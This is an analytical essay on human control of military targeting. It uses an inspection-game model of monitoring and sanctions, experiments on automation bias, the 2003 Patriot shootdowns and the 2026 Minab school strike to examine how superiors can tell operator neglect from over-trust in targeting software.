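A small game with invented numbers shows how monitoring, punishment and preferences interact. Game theorists call it an inspection game, and they worked out early versions in the 1960s for arms-control treaties.

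An operator must watch a minute of video before she approves a target. She can do the check or skip it. Her unit commander can replay the recording of her session afterwards, which always reveals whether she skipped it, or he can leave it alone. Each decides without knowing what the other has done. Six quantities matter:

- g = 10 is what the operator gains by skipping the check, such as time, safety or more targets.
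- m = 2 is what the rule is worth to her personally, so she loses 2 whenever she breaks it.
- q = 0.5 is the probability that the commander punishes a breach he has found.
- S = 40 is how much the punishment hurts her.
- k = 3 is what an inspection costs the commander.
- B = 30 is what finding a breach is worth to him, for instance because he can correct her before the next shift.

Skipping the check is therefore worth g − m = 8 to her if the commander doesn't inspect. If he does, she also faces an expected loss of qS = 20, which leaves her with −12. The payoffs below leave out, for now, the harm that a breach does to the commander whether or not he finds it.

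| | Commander inspects | Commander does not inspect |
|---|---|---|
| Operator does the check | Operator 0, commander −3 | Operator 0, commander 0 |
| Operator skips the check | Operator −12, commander 27 | Operator 8, commander 0 |

No cell of this table is stable. If the commander never inspects, the operator skips the check. If she always skips it, he should inspect, because finding a breach is worth the effort of inspecting. If he always inspects, she does the check. But if she always does the check, he should stop wasting time on inspections, and then she has a reason to skip it again.

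The only stable outcome, or equilibrium, is one in which both are unpredictable. Call the inspection rate p. The operator gains 8 by skipping and expects to lose 20p, so she is indifferent when 8 = 20p:

p = (g − m)/(qS) = 8/20 = 40%

If he inspected less often than this, she would always skip the check, and if he inspected more often, she never would. The commander makes the same kind of calculation. Call the breach rate b. An inspection brings him 30b on average and costs him 3, so he is indifferent when 30b = 3:

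b = k/B = 3/30 = 10%

Out of 1,000 decisions, then, the commander inspects 400 and the operator skips the check in 100. The commander finds 40 of those breaches and punishes 20. Nobody has to choose at random for this to happen. If the unit has many operators and the commander can't tell them apart, the 10% could equally mean that one operator in ten always skips the check and the rest never do.

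In the two formulas, the operator's own payoffs (g, m, q and S) determine how often the commander inspects, and the commander's payoffs (k and B) determine how often the operator breaks the rule. Changing one number at a time can therefore have surprising results.

| Change | Inspection rate | Breach rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40% | 10% |
| Inspection costs four times as much (k = 12) | 40% | 40% |
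| The sanction doubles (S = 80) | 20% | 10% |
| Finding a breach is worth less than looking for it (B = 2) | 0% | 100% |
| The commander rarely punishes (q = 0.1) | 100% | 100% |

When inspections take four times as much effort, breaches become four times as common, because the commander will keep inspecting only if he finds breaches more often. The effort required depends on how much superiors can observe, which may be very little in a targeting room.

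Doubling the sanction has no lasting effect on the breach rate. At first the operator is frightened and skips fewer checks. The commander then finds fewer breaches and inspects less, so she goes back to skipping one check in ten. With fewer inspections, the number of breaches he finds falls from 40 to 20 per 1,000 decisions. A minister who saw only that number would think the tougher penalty had halved breaches.

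If the commander gains less from finding a breach than he loses by inspecting, he never inspects and she never does the check. This could happen even in a unit with a strict rule, a heavy penalty and excellent recordings, if its superiors would rather not know about breaches.

In the last row, punishment is so unlikely that the operator expects to lose only 4 when the commander catches her, less than the 8 she gains, so no amount of inspection will stop her from breaking the rule. The commander still inspects because finding breaches is worth something to him. This is roughly what Feaver thinks happened in the 1990s, when civilians watched closely but officers shirked anyway because they didn't expect punishment.

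### The value of committing in advance

So far the commander has decided each time whether an inspection is worth the trouble. Suppose he instead sets up a program that picks 41% of decisions at random for inspection, tells the operators about it, and gives up the power to switch it off. Skipping the check now brings the operator a gain of 8 and an expected loss of 0.41 × 20 = 8.2. She is slightly better off doing the check every time, so the breach rate falls from 10% to zero.

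Whether the commitment is worthwhile for the commander depends on how much a breach harms him. Say a breach harms him by 30. Without the commitment, one decision in ten is a breach, so he loses 3 per decision on average. His inspections don't change that figure, because at a 10% breach rate he gains exactly as much from them as he loses by making them. With the commitment, he loses 0.41 × 3 = 1.23 per decision to inspections and nothing to breaches. The commitment therefore leaves him better off as long as a breach harms him by more than about 12.

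It can even help a commander who gains only 2 from finding a breach. Such a commander won't inspect case by case, so soldiers will skip every check. If each breach harms him by 30, he is much better off giving up 1.23 per decision to prevent breaches.

Harsher sanctions help once the commander has committed to an inspection rate. With the sanction doubled to 80, he needs to inspect only slightly more than 20% of decisions, which about halves his costs. Harsher sanctions also help when something else fixes the inspection rate. If the unit has one inspector who can review only 30% of decisions, the original sanction doesn't deter the operator, because she gains 8 from a breach and expects to lose only 6. The doubled sanction deters her because it raises her expected loss to 12. Harsher sanctions leave the breach rate unchanged only when the commander is free to cut back on inspections as behaviour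 improves.

The promise is hard to keep because, when it works, the commander reviews 410 of every 1,000 recordings and finds no breaches. A staff officer looking for savings will notice this, and so will the commander on a busy night. If he stops reviewing, the operators will eventually find out and the breaches will return, so it has to be difficult for him to stop.

The treaty Benvenisti and Cohen describe does something similar for a government, since the government cannot repeal the law alone or call off a foreign prosecutor. They explain that governments are wary of this because a court that can punish soldiers against their government's wishes can also punish them for doing what their government told them to do. They think this wariness is why international criminal law developed much more slowly than the laws of war.

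The operator and the commander may also have moves that the game leaves out. Coletta and Feaver (2006), in *Civilian monitoring of U.S. military operations in the information age*, studied how commanders respond when new technology lets a president follow operations closely. They expected commanders who saw their autonomy disappearing to bargain more, tacitly, with the president over how many resources he committed to a crisis. A unit commander under a strict inspection regime might likewise tell headquarters, perhaps correctly, that he needs twice the staff to hit the same number of targets.

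### Do soldiers really calculate like this?

Many officers would find this picture of their profession insulting. They follow rules because it is their duty, or because years of training have made it a habit. Samuel Huntington, whose 1957 book *The Soldier and the State* dominated the field before Feaver, made professionalism the basis of civilian control. He argued that a professional officer corps will obey any legitimate government if civilians leave officers a sphere of their own.

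Feaver replies that his model already includes duty, because honour is one of its preferences. In the game, duty is part of m. An operator who values the rule at more than 10 does the check even if nobody ever inspects. *Agency Theory* adds that Huntington's argument is nearly circular, because he defines professional officers as those who submit to civilians and then explains their submission by their professionalism.

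That is a fair criticism of Huntington, but Feaver's reply has a similar weakness. If we infer that an operator has a high m because he does the check, or a low m because he skips it, no behaviour could count against the theory. To test it, someone would have to measure m separately, perhaps by finding out what operators do when they are sure nobody will look.

The game gives some idea of how much a sense of duty can reduce breaches. Suppose that only some operators are tempted to skip the check, that the others always do it, and that the commander can't tell which are which. If 30% are tempted, the breach rate is still 10% and the commander still inspects 40% of decisions. If 5% are tempted, he stops inspecting, because only one inspection in twenty would find a breach, and the tempted operators then skip every check without being caught. In this example, conscientious operators lower the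 breach rate only if they make up more than 90% of the total.

Soldiers can also feel a duty to follow a rule and still disagree about what it means. *Principled Agents* (2017), an article on the culture of the US armed services, builds on agency theory and argues that each of the four services interprets ambiguous policies through its own cultural logic. Two officers from different services could both be devoted to "appropriate levels of human judgment" and run their targeting rooms quite differently. Neither would think they were shirking, and a higher value of m wouldn't make them agree.

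Another objection is that people in combat, such as an operator with rockets landing nearby, don't have time to multiply q by S. Benvenisti and Cohen give economists' standard answer, taken from Gary Becker, that people can act as if they were weighing costs and benefits without being aware of it. There is some evidence that soldiers respond to monitoring even in terrible conditions. In the trenches of the First World War, men on both sides tacitly cooperated to avoid killing each other and became expert at deceiving the officers who tried to make them fight. However, they had years in the same places to learn how. Many important decisions in a targeting room are also made in calmer moments, as when the unit commander decides how many targets an operator should get through in an hour.

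Combat also changes the numbers. If skipping the check might save the operator's life, g could rise from 10 to 30. She then gains 28 by skipping it and expects to lose at most 20, so she skips it even if she knows the commander will inspect. Agency theorists can therefore say that their model predicts that threats fail under fire.

Agency models are less useful for breaches that involve no choice. Benvenisti and Cohen quote older military manuals that attribute most violations to subordinates' ignorance or excessive zeal. A soldier who doesn't know he is breaking a rule can't respond to the penalty for breaking it, so he needs training instead.

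The last objection is moral, because agency theory takes the principal's wishes as the standard and the principal may be wrong. Feaver accepts this in a passage that *Agency Theory* quotes: "In a democracy, civilians have the right to be wrong." On this view, officers should advise against a foolish policy, strenuously if necessary, and then carry it out. *A Primer on US Civil–Military Relations for National Security* cites him for the same principle, that civilians who know less than the experts are "still rightfully in charge".

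Some scholars would allow senior officers to resign in protest in a few extreme cases. *The Irony of American Civil-Military Relations* (2015) describes a reply by the political scientist Jim Golby, who could not find plausible real cases that met their criteria. He thought that encouraging officers to resign would damage the trust civilians need in military advice.

This is a reasonable answer when a president wants an unwise but lawful war. It is less convincing for human-control rules, which exist largely to protect people who have no vote in the country attacking them. It also assumes that the principal wants one thing. Suppose a legislature requires a human check, but the defence minister, under pressure for results, lets commanders know that he would like faster strikes. An operator who insists on her minute of video is working as the legislature wants, but the minister would see it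 as shirking. If commanders start to punish slowness, she risks being sanctioned for following the rule.

Benvenisti and Cohen take this possibility more seriously than Feaver does. They expect a government to be more tempted to break the laws of war, or to interpret them in its own favour, when it doesn't need outside help to control its troops. They also point out that the law can protect soldiers from their superiors as well as superiors from their soldiers. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the American president sought more discretion in how to fight, but the military insisted on keeping to the laws of war.

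## Over-trust in the machine compared with deliberate neglect of the check

The inspection game assumes that an operator who breaks the rule chose to break it. Suppose instead that software marks a bakery van as a military supply truck, and that two operators on different shifts each approve it after ten seconds, leaving identical log entries. One wanted to clear her queue and pressed the key without looking at the video. The other looked and noticed bread crates in the back, but he assumed the software had information he lacked and approved the van anyway.

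The colleague's mistake is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output when other available evidence should raise doubt. It can lead an operator to act on bad advice, which psychologists call an error of commission, or to overlook something the software didn't flag, such as an ambulance, which they call an error of omission. The opposite tendency is algorithm aversion, in which people reject a machine's advice in favour of their own judgment despite evidence that the machine is more reliable. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) give the example of the USS Vincennes, an American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. In their account, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the plane as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected that identification.

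The man who saw the bread crates needs training in how the software fails, or a screen that makes him record what he sees before it shows him the machine's answer. Threatening to punish him won't help much, since he thought he was doing his job, and could push him into rejecting the software's good advice. The woman who didn't look already knows how to check a van, so her commander has to change her incentives or inspect her work more reliably. A commander who confuses the two problems may pay for a course that changes nothing or punish people for honest mistakes.

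Some cases combine over-trust with deliberate neglect. An operator who believes the software is never wrong will see little value in a rule that requires her to check it, so she deliberately skips the check. Showing her the software's mistakes might correct both problems. Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues describe another mixture, called moral buffering, in *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?* People defer to a machine, often without realising it, because they can then share the blame if things go badly. Avoiding blame is the kind of motive agency theory deals with, though the operator may sincerely describe her deference as trust.

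### Friend or foe in ten seconds

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023, published in a journal in 2024), the former Pentagon official Michael Horowitz and the researcher Lauren Kahn measured how readily ordinary people defer to a machine in a military task. They surveyed 9,000 adults, 1,000 each in the United States, Russia, China, France, Australia, Japan, South Korea, Sweden and the United Kingdom.

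Each participant learned to tell their own country's military aircraft from an enemy's by features such as the shape of the wings and tail. They practised on five pictures with no time limit and found out after each one whether they were right. They then completed ten test rounds, five easier and five harder, with ten or seven seconds to identify an aircraft whose features were partly or entirely hidden.

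After each first answer, a "team member" usually recommended an answer, and the participant could switch or stay. Horowitz and Kahn varied three things about this advice at random:

- whether it came from an AI algorithm or a human analyst;
- whether the adviser had "undergone extensive testing and training" or was still being tested and trained;
- whether it was right.

That makes eight conditions. In a ninth, the control, participants got no advice and no chance to change their answer.

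Participants switched their answers in 23% of the rounds with advice. Because the advice was right or wrong at random, it would have matched their first answer about half the time, giving them no reason to switch in those rounds. They may therefore have switched in up to 46% of the rounds where the advice differed from their first answer.

Horowitz and Kahn scored participants on their knowledge of AI, their familiarity with it and their experience of using it. The predicted chance of switching to an AI's answer was 20% for people with the lowest combined score, 25% for those in the middle of the scale and 16% for those at the top. They see this as a version of the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it. If they are right, a short introductory course on AI could make operators more gullible. The evidence for the top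 of the scale is thin, though, because only 25 of about 9,000 people answered both quiz questions about AI correctly.

People who were good at the task relied on the AI less. Those who got every practice picture right switched to its answer 18% of the time, compared with over 25% for those who got none right.

Switching can be reasonable. On average, participants identified 2.65 of the five practice aircraft correctly, barely better than chance. Someone who knows he is guessing has good reason to take advice from an extensively tested system. The 23% therefore measures reliance on advice, and some of that reliance was sensible.

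### The West Point cadets

In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues ran the same experiment at West Point, the academy that trains many of the US Army's future officers. The director of a compulsory international relations course emailed 529 cadets and offered them a bonus worth 0.1% of the course's points. Of these, 236 completed the survey, in a median of 12 minutes. The researchers compared the cadets with the 702 people from the nine-country survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

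Kahn and colleagues measured automation bias only in the easier rounds, where participants could check the AI's answer against the picture. Cadets switched to the AI's wrong answer in 20 of 516 rounds (3.9%), and the public in 143 of 1,592 (9.0%). Both totals appear to include rounds in which the AI was right, so the percentages understate how often people followed it when it was wrong. When the researchers counted only rounds with wrong advice and adjusted for age, sex, practice scores, background in AI and attitudes to it, the predicted rate was 8.3% for cadets (95% confidence interval 4.4% to 12.1%) and 18.2% for the public (15.0% to 21.3%).

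Cadets also paid more attention to how well tested the adviser was. They switched in 8.5% of rounds when the adviser had undergone extensive testing and 4.6% when it was still being tested, and it made little difference whether the adviser was a human or an AI. Among the public, the corresponding rates were 11.7% and 11.4%. (The paper's summary statistics put overall switching higher, at 14% for cadets and 23% for the public, so the comparison between the groups is more reliable than the exact levels.)

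Kahn and colleagues expected cadets to show less algorithm aversion too, but found no difference. By their measure, cadets rejected correct advice in 44.4% of rounds and the public in 45.1%. However, the researchers seem to have counted every round in which the AI was right and the cadet kept his first answer, including rounds in which he already agreed with the AI and so rejected nothing. Multiplying 236 cadets by five easy rounds, and by the 44% of rounds in which an AI gave advice, yields about 519, almost exactly the total of 516. The researchers concede that their measure can't distinguish distrust of the AI from confidence in one's own answer.

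They conclude that the cadets are better calibrated than the public, meaning that the cadets' trust is closer to what the adviser's reliability justifies. They suggest that military education and exposure to AI can reduce automation bias, though they say they cannot prove the training caused the difference. They describe their results as the first direct experimental evidence on automation bias in a military population.

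That caution is justified, because the groups differed in several other ways. Cadets got 77% of the practice pictures right and the public only 52%, so cadets were better able to spot the AI's mistakes. The cadets attended an American academy, while the public came from nine countries. The public answered in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, and AI tools spread quickly in between. Kahn and colleagues reply that recognising an aircraft doesn't depend on knowing about technology, and that the average person's understanding of AI has probably not changed much. They may be right, but no statistical adjustment can settle it, because the two groups were never surveyed in the same year.

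Even if training explains the whole difference, few soldiers have had this training. Horowitz told Defense One that the cadets' preparation is "probably not representative of the average military right now" (*West Pointers can be trained to better evaluate, appreciate AI, study finds*, 2026).

### What a twelve-minute survey leaves out

The cadets were not under fire and had not been awake for twenty hours. No commander was waiting for targets or had ordered them to hurry. Stress and fatigue might make an officer rely on the machine more, or ignore it, as happened on the Vincennes.

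The design also gave participants almost no opportunity to neglect the check. Every participant had to identify the aircraft before seeing the advice, whereas an operator in a targeting room usually sees the software's mark first. A cadet could still click at random, but he gained little by doing so and had no queue of targets to clear. The survey can therefore show how people weigh advice once they have looked at a picture, but not whether they would look.

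The machine in the experiment was also wrong about half the time, far more often than an army would want from a system it fielded. A real system might be wrong once in several hundred targets, and a cadet who catches frequent errors might miss such a rare one. Kahn and colleagues cite a review of earlier experiments in which people made more automation bias errors when the machine was consistently very accurate than when its accuracy varied.

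An experiment by Dobos and colleagues came closer to a decision to use force. They showed 81 trainee officers at the Australian Defence Force Academy video clips of about 20 seconds each. Each trainee played the gunner of a remote weapon 500 metres away, protecting colleagues on a reconnaissance mission, and was to fire only after positively identifying hostile intent. In some clips a stranger carried a weapon, and in others a phone or a camera. Some clips had boxes and labels imitating object-recognition software, and some of the labels were wrong.

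Wrong labels didn't mislead the trainees to a statistically significant degree, and correct ones didn't significantly help, even though the trainees made more mistakes in one series of clips when the stranger held a camera instead of a rifle. Dobos and colleagues think the trainees mostly trusted their own eyes. The instructions may have encouraged this by warning that labels could be wrong. The sample of 81 may also have been too small to detect a modest effect.

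Trainees in both military samples mostly resisted bad advice when they could see the evidence. Crews of the Patriot, an American air-defense missile system, had much less evidence to look at during the 2003 invasion of Iraq.

### The Patriot shootdowns

The Patriot batteries in Iraq and Kuwait were there to stop ballistic missiles, but they could also defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radars. In the early hours of 23 March, local time, a British Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait when a symbol on a Patriot crew's radar screen indicated that an anti-radiation missile was flying straight at them. The crew fired and killed the Tornado's pilot and navigator.

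The crew themselves decided to fire. They had about a minute to decide, according to the British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), a summary of the Royal Air Force inquiry. They first checked for a signal from the aircraft's identification friend or foe (IFF) system, which answers a coded radio query to show that an aircraft is friendly, and got no response. If they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed, but waiting could have killed them if the symbol had been correct.

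Other people had made most of the decisions that led to the mistake. The computer's criteria for identifying anti-radiation missiles covered missiles from all over the world, not just those Iraq might have, and were so broad that a Tornado coming in to land met them. The US Army had trained Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. The training concentrated on generic threats and gave little attention to recognising false alarms. This crew's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they reached headquarters through a neighbouring battery's radio and could not see the wider airspace picture. Nobody had loaded the codes for one of the two relevant IFF modes. The other mode was working on the ground, but the Tornado's own IFF had a fault that its crew didn't know about.

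The Ministry of Defence concluded that the crew had followed their rules of engagement. US Central Command's separate inquiry found no negligence, and nobody was disciplined, according to American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004).

The crew had some reason to trust the machine. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Secretary of Defense, found that Patriots engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending, and destroyed at least eight. It described the operating protocol as largely automatic and said that heavy missile attacks would require this. In Iraq, however, coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties, more than 4,000 for every missile engaged.

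With so many friendly aircraft, most of even a very accurate system's alarms can be false. Suppose, with invented error rates, that a system recognises every real missile and mistakes only one friendly flight in 4,000 for a missile. Over 41,000 flights, it raises about ten false alarms. It also flags nine real missiles, so a missile symbol is slightly more likely to mark a friendly aircraft than a missile. A crew member who knew only that the system correctly identified 99.975% of friendly flights would not know this.

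The other fatal case is harder to judge. On 2 April, two US Navy F/A-18 jets were returning to their aircraft carrier over central Iraq. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) describes how a Patriot battery mistook one of them for an Iraqi missile and reported it to the air defense command center, which also designated it a missile. Seconds later, a second battery made the same mistake and concluded that the supposed missile was aimed at the battery itself. Each unit's report made the others more confident, and the center ordered the launch of two missiles, which killed the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

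NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown* reports that the inquiry found soldiers had violated standard procedures for launching the missiles, but the inquiry's public summary gave no details. The soldiers might have skipped a check they had time for, or misunderstood a procedure in the confusion. Central Command decided that no disciplinary action was warranted, which is consistent with an honest mistake but also with Feaver's point that superiors who find a breach may be unwilling to punish it. The U.S. Army said in December 2004 that it had changed hardware, software, tactics and procedures after the war. Those changes address error and would do little about neglect.

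### Would trained officers resist bad advice?

The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado was fully trained, so training alone doesn't protect people from a machine's mistakes. The content of the training matters. Patriot crews had learned simply to trust their system, whereas West Point tries to teach cadets to match their trust to a system's proven accuracy.

The cadets and the Australian trainees could also compare the machine's answer with a picture. The Patriot crew's main independent check was the IFF query, and the lack of a reply seemed to confirm the computer's answer. A well-trained sceptic in their position would have had reasons to hesitate, such as the huge number of friendly aircraft and IFF's poor record in exercises, but would have seen nothing on the screen that clearly contradicted the symbol.

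The experiments therefore support a modest version of the claim. Young officers who can see the evidence themselves and have some idea of how reliable the adviser is follow bad advice less often than civilians do, but they still follow some of it. Suppose the cadets' 8.3% rate carried over to a targeting room, which nobody has shown, and an operator reviewed forty targets an hour, four of which the software had got wrong. He would approve about one wrong target every three hours because the software had changed his mind, and others because he had made the same mistake as the software.

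Officers can also follow bad advice because their orders tell them to. Kahn and colleagues warn that standard operating procedures might instruct staff to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants. The fault would then lie with the senior officers who wrote the procedure, and an operator who followed it would not be showing automation bias. Kahn and colleagues think something like this may have happened with Lavender, the Israeli targeting system. They believe early reports that operators had only seconds to decide were probably wrong, and that the army's use of the system reflected the confidence levels its commanders had accepted. They base this view on a single press investigation.

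It is sometimes right to tell people to trust a machine. Kahn (2025), in *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading*, points out that the US Navy tells F/A-18 pilots to keep their hands off the control stick during catapult launches, because the flight computer controls the aircraft more safely. The Navy has good evidence that this is safer, and the task is much the same every time. A procedure that tells operators to approve any target above a certain confidence score needs equally good evidence, gathered in conditions like those in which they will use it.

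This kind of over-trust is the most awkward for a principal to discover. Inspecting the operators reveals nothing because they are complying, and retraining them to be sceptical would put them at odds with their orders, so someone has to change the procedure. The Defense Science Board recommended roughly that for Patriot, calling for more operator involvement and control, with new software, displays and training to make it possible.

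### Telling error from neglect

A commander who wants to know why his operators approve wrong targets can plant false targets among real ones and see how the operators respond. The table shows what he might expect from an operator who skips the check and from one who does it but trusts the software too much.

| Observation | Operator who skips the check | Operator who looks but over-trusts |
|---|---|---|
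| An obviously false target, such as a school bus marked as a tank | Approves it | Usually rejects it |
| A subtly false target, such as a farm truck marked as an army truck | Approves it | Often approves it |
| Time spent on each target | Very short, or much the same for every target | Longer, especially when the picture is unclear |
| Rejections | Almost none, or unrelated to the software's mistakes | Few, but mostly of targets that are wrong |
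| Accuracy when the commander announces that he will inspect everything | Rises sharply | Changes less |

None of these signs is conclusive. In severe cases of automation bias, people accept a machine's answer even against plain evidence, so an operator might look at the school bus and still approve it as a target. The announced inspection is probably the most informative test, because it changes the operator's incentives but leaves her skill and the software unchanged. If she then catches every planted target, she was able to do so all along. However, an operator who trusts the software may also look harder when someone is watching, so a small improvement doesn't prove neglect.

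An operator who approves a target in four seconds can't have watched a minute of video, but taking a full minute doesn't prove that she watched it. A short average review time may only mean that most of her targets were easy, so the commander should check whether she slows down for difficult ones. He should also try giving her more time. If her mistakes disappear, the pace he set was to blame, not carelessness or too much trust in the machine.

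A commander can learn little from an operator's rejection rate unless he knows how often the software is wrong. If the software gets one target in ten wrong, the chance that a batch of forty contains no mistakes is 0.9⁴⁰, or about 1.5%, so an operator who approves all forty has almost certainly missed something. If it gets one in a hundred wrong, the chance is 0.99⁴⁰, or about 67%, and a careful operator would usually approve the whole batch. The commander would need many hundreds of decisions to learn much from an operator's record. And once operators know he is counting rejections, they can reject a few targets at random.

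Planted targets avoid that problem because the commander already knows the right answer. They are dangerous in a real operation, though, because a missile may be on its way to an approved target within minutes, and someone has to be certain of stopping it. An exercise is safer, but the operators know they are being watched.

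## What superiors can observe and what it costs them

A commander can plant false targets in an exercise, but he can't test his operators on every strike. Most of the time he has to judge them from the damage on the ground, computer records and what people tell him afterwards.

### Outcomes, clicks and judgment

When an operator approves a farmhouse as a target, her superiors might want to know about the outcome, her action or the judgment behind it. The outcome includes what the missile did, whether the house was a command post and who was inside. The action is what she did at her screen, such as playing the video and pressing the key. The judgment is how she interpreted the video and whether anything in it could have changed her mind. A human-control rule is about judgment, which is by far the hardest of the three to observe.

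Outcomes are hard to check. Someone has to fly a drone over the ruins or go there in person, and a ruined command post can look much like a ruined farmhouse. Good outcomes also don't prove that an operator reviewed the targets carefully. Suppose the software is right about 95 targets in 100. An operator who approves everything without looking is right 95 times, while a colleague who catches four of the five mistakes is right 99 times. To tell them apart by results, a commander would have to work out what each of about a hundred destroyed buildings had been, for each operator.

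Superiors can record operators' actions with very little effort or expense. The program that displays a target can store the time, the user's name, the picture on the screen and how long the window stayed open. Superiors can use this log to spot an approval made in four seconds, but they can't tell from it whether an operator who let the video play was watching.

Software records hardly any of an operator's judgment. The closest record is a written reason for each decision. If each reason takes thirty seconds to type, a thousand targets require more than eight hours of typing, and the operator can paste in the same sentence every time. An eye-tracking camera would show that she looked at a truck outside a house, but not what she concluded from it.

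If a person reviewing a machine's target list repeats the machine's whole analysis, there is little point in using the machine, according to an opinion article in The Cipher Brief. She can instead make a sanity check, rejecting targets that look nothing like what she expects. The article calls this valuable but says it doesn't let her verify the machine's reasoning. It compares her to Microsoft's "digital escorts", whom ProPublica described in 2025. To satisfy Pentagon restrictions on foreign access to sensitive systems, the company hired Americans to enter changes on behalf of engineers in China. The escorts often didn't understand what they were entering, though a log of the work would presumably have shown an American making every change.

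### Police patrols and fire alarms

In 1984 the political scientists Mathew McCubbins and Thomas Schwartz distinguished two ways the US Congress finds out what government agencies are doing. In "police patrol" oversight, legislators look for violations on their own initiative, examining a sample of an agency's work through audits, inspections and hearings. In "fire alarm" oversight, they set up procedures that let other people complain, and investigate when somebody does.

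McCubbins and Schwartz argued that legislators sensibly preferred alarms to patrols, in reply to critics who had accused Congress of neglecting oversight because it patrolled so little. Patrols take up time examining harmless conduct and can still miss harmful conduct. With an alarm, the people who were harmed do much of the searching at their own expense, and the legislator gets the credit for helping them.

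This works if those people know that something went wrong, can reach someone with power over the agency, and have some evidence. American soldiers meet these conditions fairly well. On 1 March 2026 an Iranian drone killed six US Army reservists at a command post in Port Shuaiba, Kuwait. Major Stephen Ramsbottom, a survivor, alleged that senior officers had ignored warnings about the post's weak defenses. He complained to the armed services committees of both houses of Congress, according to CBS News' *Army investigation defends handling of deadly Iranian drone strike*, and the Army briefed at least three of the bereaved families in person.

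Even this alarm achieved little. The nine-month investigation recommended no disciplinary action, and the Army has not published the full report. IBTimes UK's *Army Inquiry Recommends No Disciplinary Action Over US Soldiers' Deaths in Kuwait* cites an official who told the Associated Press that identifying misconduct would have required a different type of inquiry.

Foreign victims are much worse placed. On 1 September 2026 American strikes killed five civilians in the Iranian port town of Kuhestak, four of them guests at a wedding. Truthout's *US Strikes on an Iranian Wedding Killed 5* reports that Vice President JD Vance was "extremely skeptical" of the Iranian accounts but promised that the government would investigate. The outlet found no sign of an investigation. The families have no member of Congress to write to, and unlike Ramsbottom they never saw the planning. They know who died,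 but the records of who approved the target, and on what evidence, are classified. A weapon that finishes its attack without a communications link, as Ukraine's test drones reportedly did near Bakhmut, may leave no records at all.

### A thousand targets in a day

If complaints are unreliable, superiors have to patrol, which takes people. US Central Command (Centcom), which runs American operations in the Middle East, claimed to have struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war against Iran, according to Homeland Security Newswire. If one person spent 30 minutes reviewing each target, 1,000 targets would take 500 person-hours, or about 21 reviewers on duty at all times that day. The 30 minutes is an assumption, and the workload rises or falls in proportion to it.

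| Review time per target | Person-hours for 1,000 targets | Reviewers at work at any moment over 24 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 90 seconds | 25 | 1 |
| 10 minutes | 167 | 7 |
| 30 minutes | 500 | 21 |
| 1 hour | 1,000 | 42 |
| 4 hours | 4,000 | 167 |

With 12-hour shifts, the number of staff is twice the figure in the last column. The totals also leave out targets that reviewers reject. To check the reviewers, a superior could repeat their work on 41% of targets, the rate that prevented all breaches in the inspection game. This would take him another 205 hours, which is the cost k in that game.

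Still, 42 people on 12-hour shifts is not many for a force that can hit a thousand targets in a day. A Tomahawk cruise missile costs well over a million dollars, several times an analyst's yearly pay. Trained analysts are harder to find than the money to pay them, and a mobile rocket launcher may drive away before a half-hour review is over. But planners can review buildings weeks before a war, since buildings don't move. Spread over a week, the same 500 hours of review would take only three people working at a time.

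Review time also matters less than the information the reviewer has. If six people in turn each spend five minutes on a target using the same old database entry, the target has had half an hour of human review, but nobody has learned anything new about it.

### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war, two Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. They killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children. The fullest account of what went wrong comes from officials involved in the Pentagon's internal investigation, who spoke anonymously to Bloomberg. The Los Angeles Times published it as *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026).

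The school stood on land that had been part of a compound of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a branch of Iran's military. American records still classified the site as military, although the school had operated openly for years. In 2019 an American analyst noticed that the site had changed and logged this in a system that wasn't connected to the main intelligence database used for targeting. The Maven Smart System received the site with its old classification and recommended it as a target for the first day.

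The officials described an accumulation of small failures, not one disastrous decision. The White House wanted an overwhelming opening attack, which left less time to finalise targets. With Maven, staff did work on target lists in minutes that used to take hours. Some Centcom staff expected the software to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence, though it isn't clear why. Nobody from the command's civilian-harm team reviewed the site.

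The Pentagon has not published any of this as an official finding. Stewart and Ali reported for Reuters in *Pentagon believes U.S. struck Iran girls elementary school, killing 150* that investigators thought within days that American forces were probably responsible. Later in March, Hegseth announced a formal investigation under a general from outside Centcom and promised to share the truth "when we have it", according to Fox News' *Hegseth announces Pentagon probe into deadly strike on Iranian school* (2026). KABC's *Pentagon Nears Completion of Investigation Into Deadly Iran School Strike* (2026) reported that the investigation was in its final stages by 19 June. In July, however, CNN reported that the Pentagon had for months failed to start the last phase. Sputnik, a Russian state outlet, relayed CNN's story in *Pentagon Yet to Launch Final Phase of Probe Into Deadly Strike* (2026).

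In a Fox News interview that month, President Trump said he doubted that anyone could ever establish the facts. Officials cited by Bloomberg said some Pentagon personnel had known within hours of the strike that the United States was responsible.

In October Hegseth's advisers told colleagues that the report would not come out before the midterm elections in November, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. It does not seem to have come out by early December either. The House Armed Services Committee's defense bill would require the Pentagon to submit the report within 30 days of completing it. Congress is the principal here, but the department it wants to check controls the evidence and also the deadline, because it decides when the report is complete. Officials told Bloomberg that the report had been nearly complete for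 months, while a Pentagon spokesperson said the investigation was still going on.

The role of AI remains in dispute, partly because people mean different things by it. The officials Bloomberg cited said that staff relied too much on the AI in Maven. Palantir, which makes Maven, replied that it isn't responsible for the underlying data or for spotting deficiencies in it, and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. Both accounts could be true. The wrong classification was years old and came from the military's own records, so the strike could have happened without any software error. If the officials are right, staff mistakenly believed that Maven was running a check that nobody had set it up to run.

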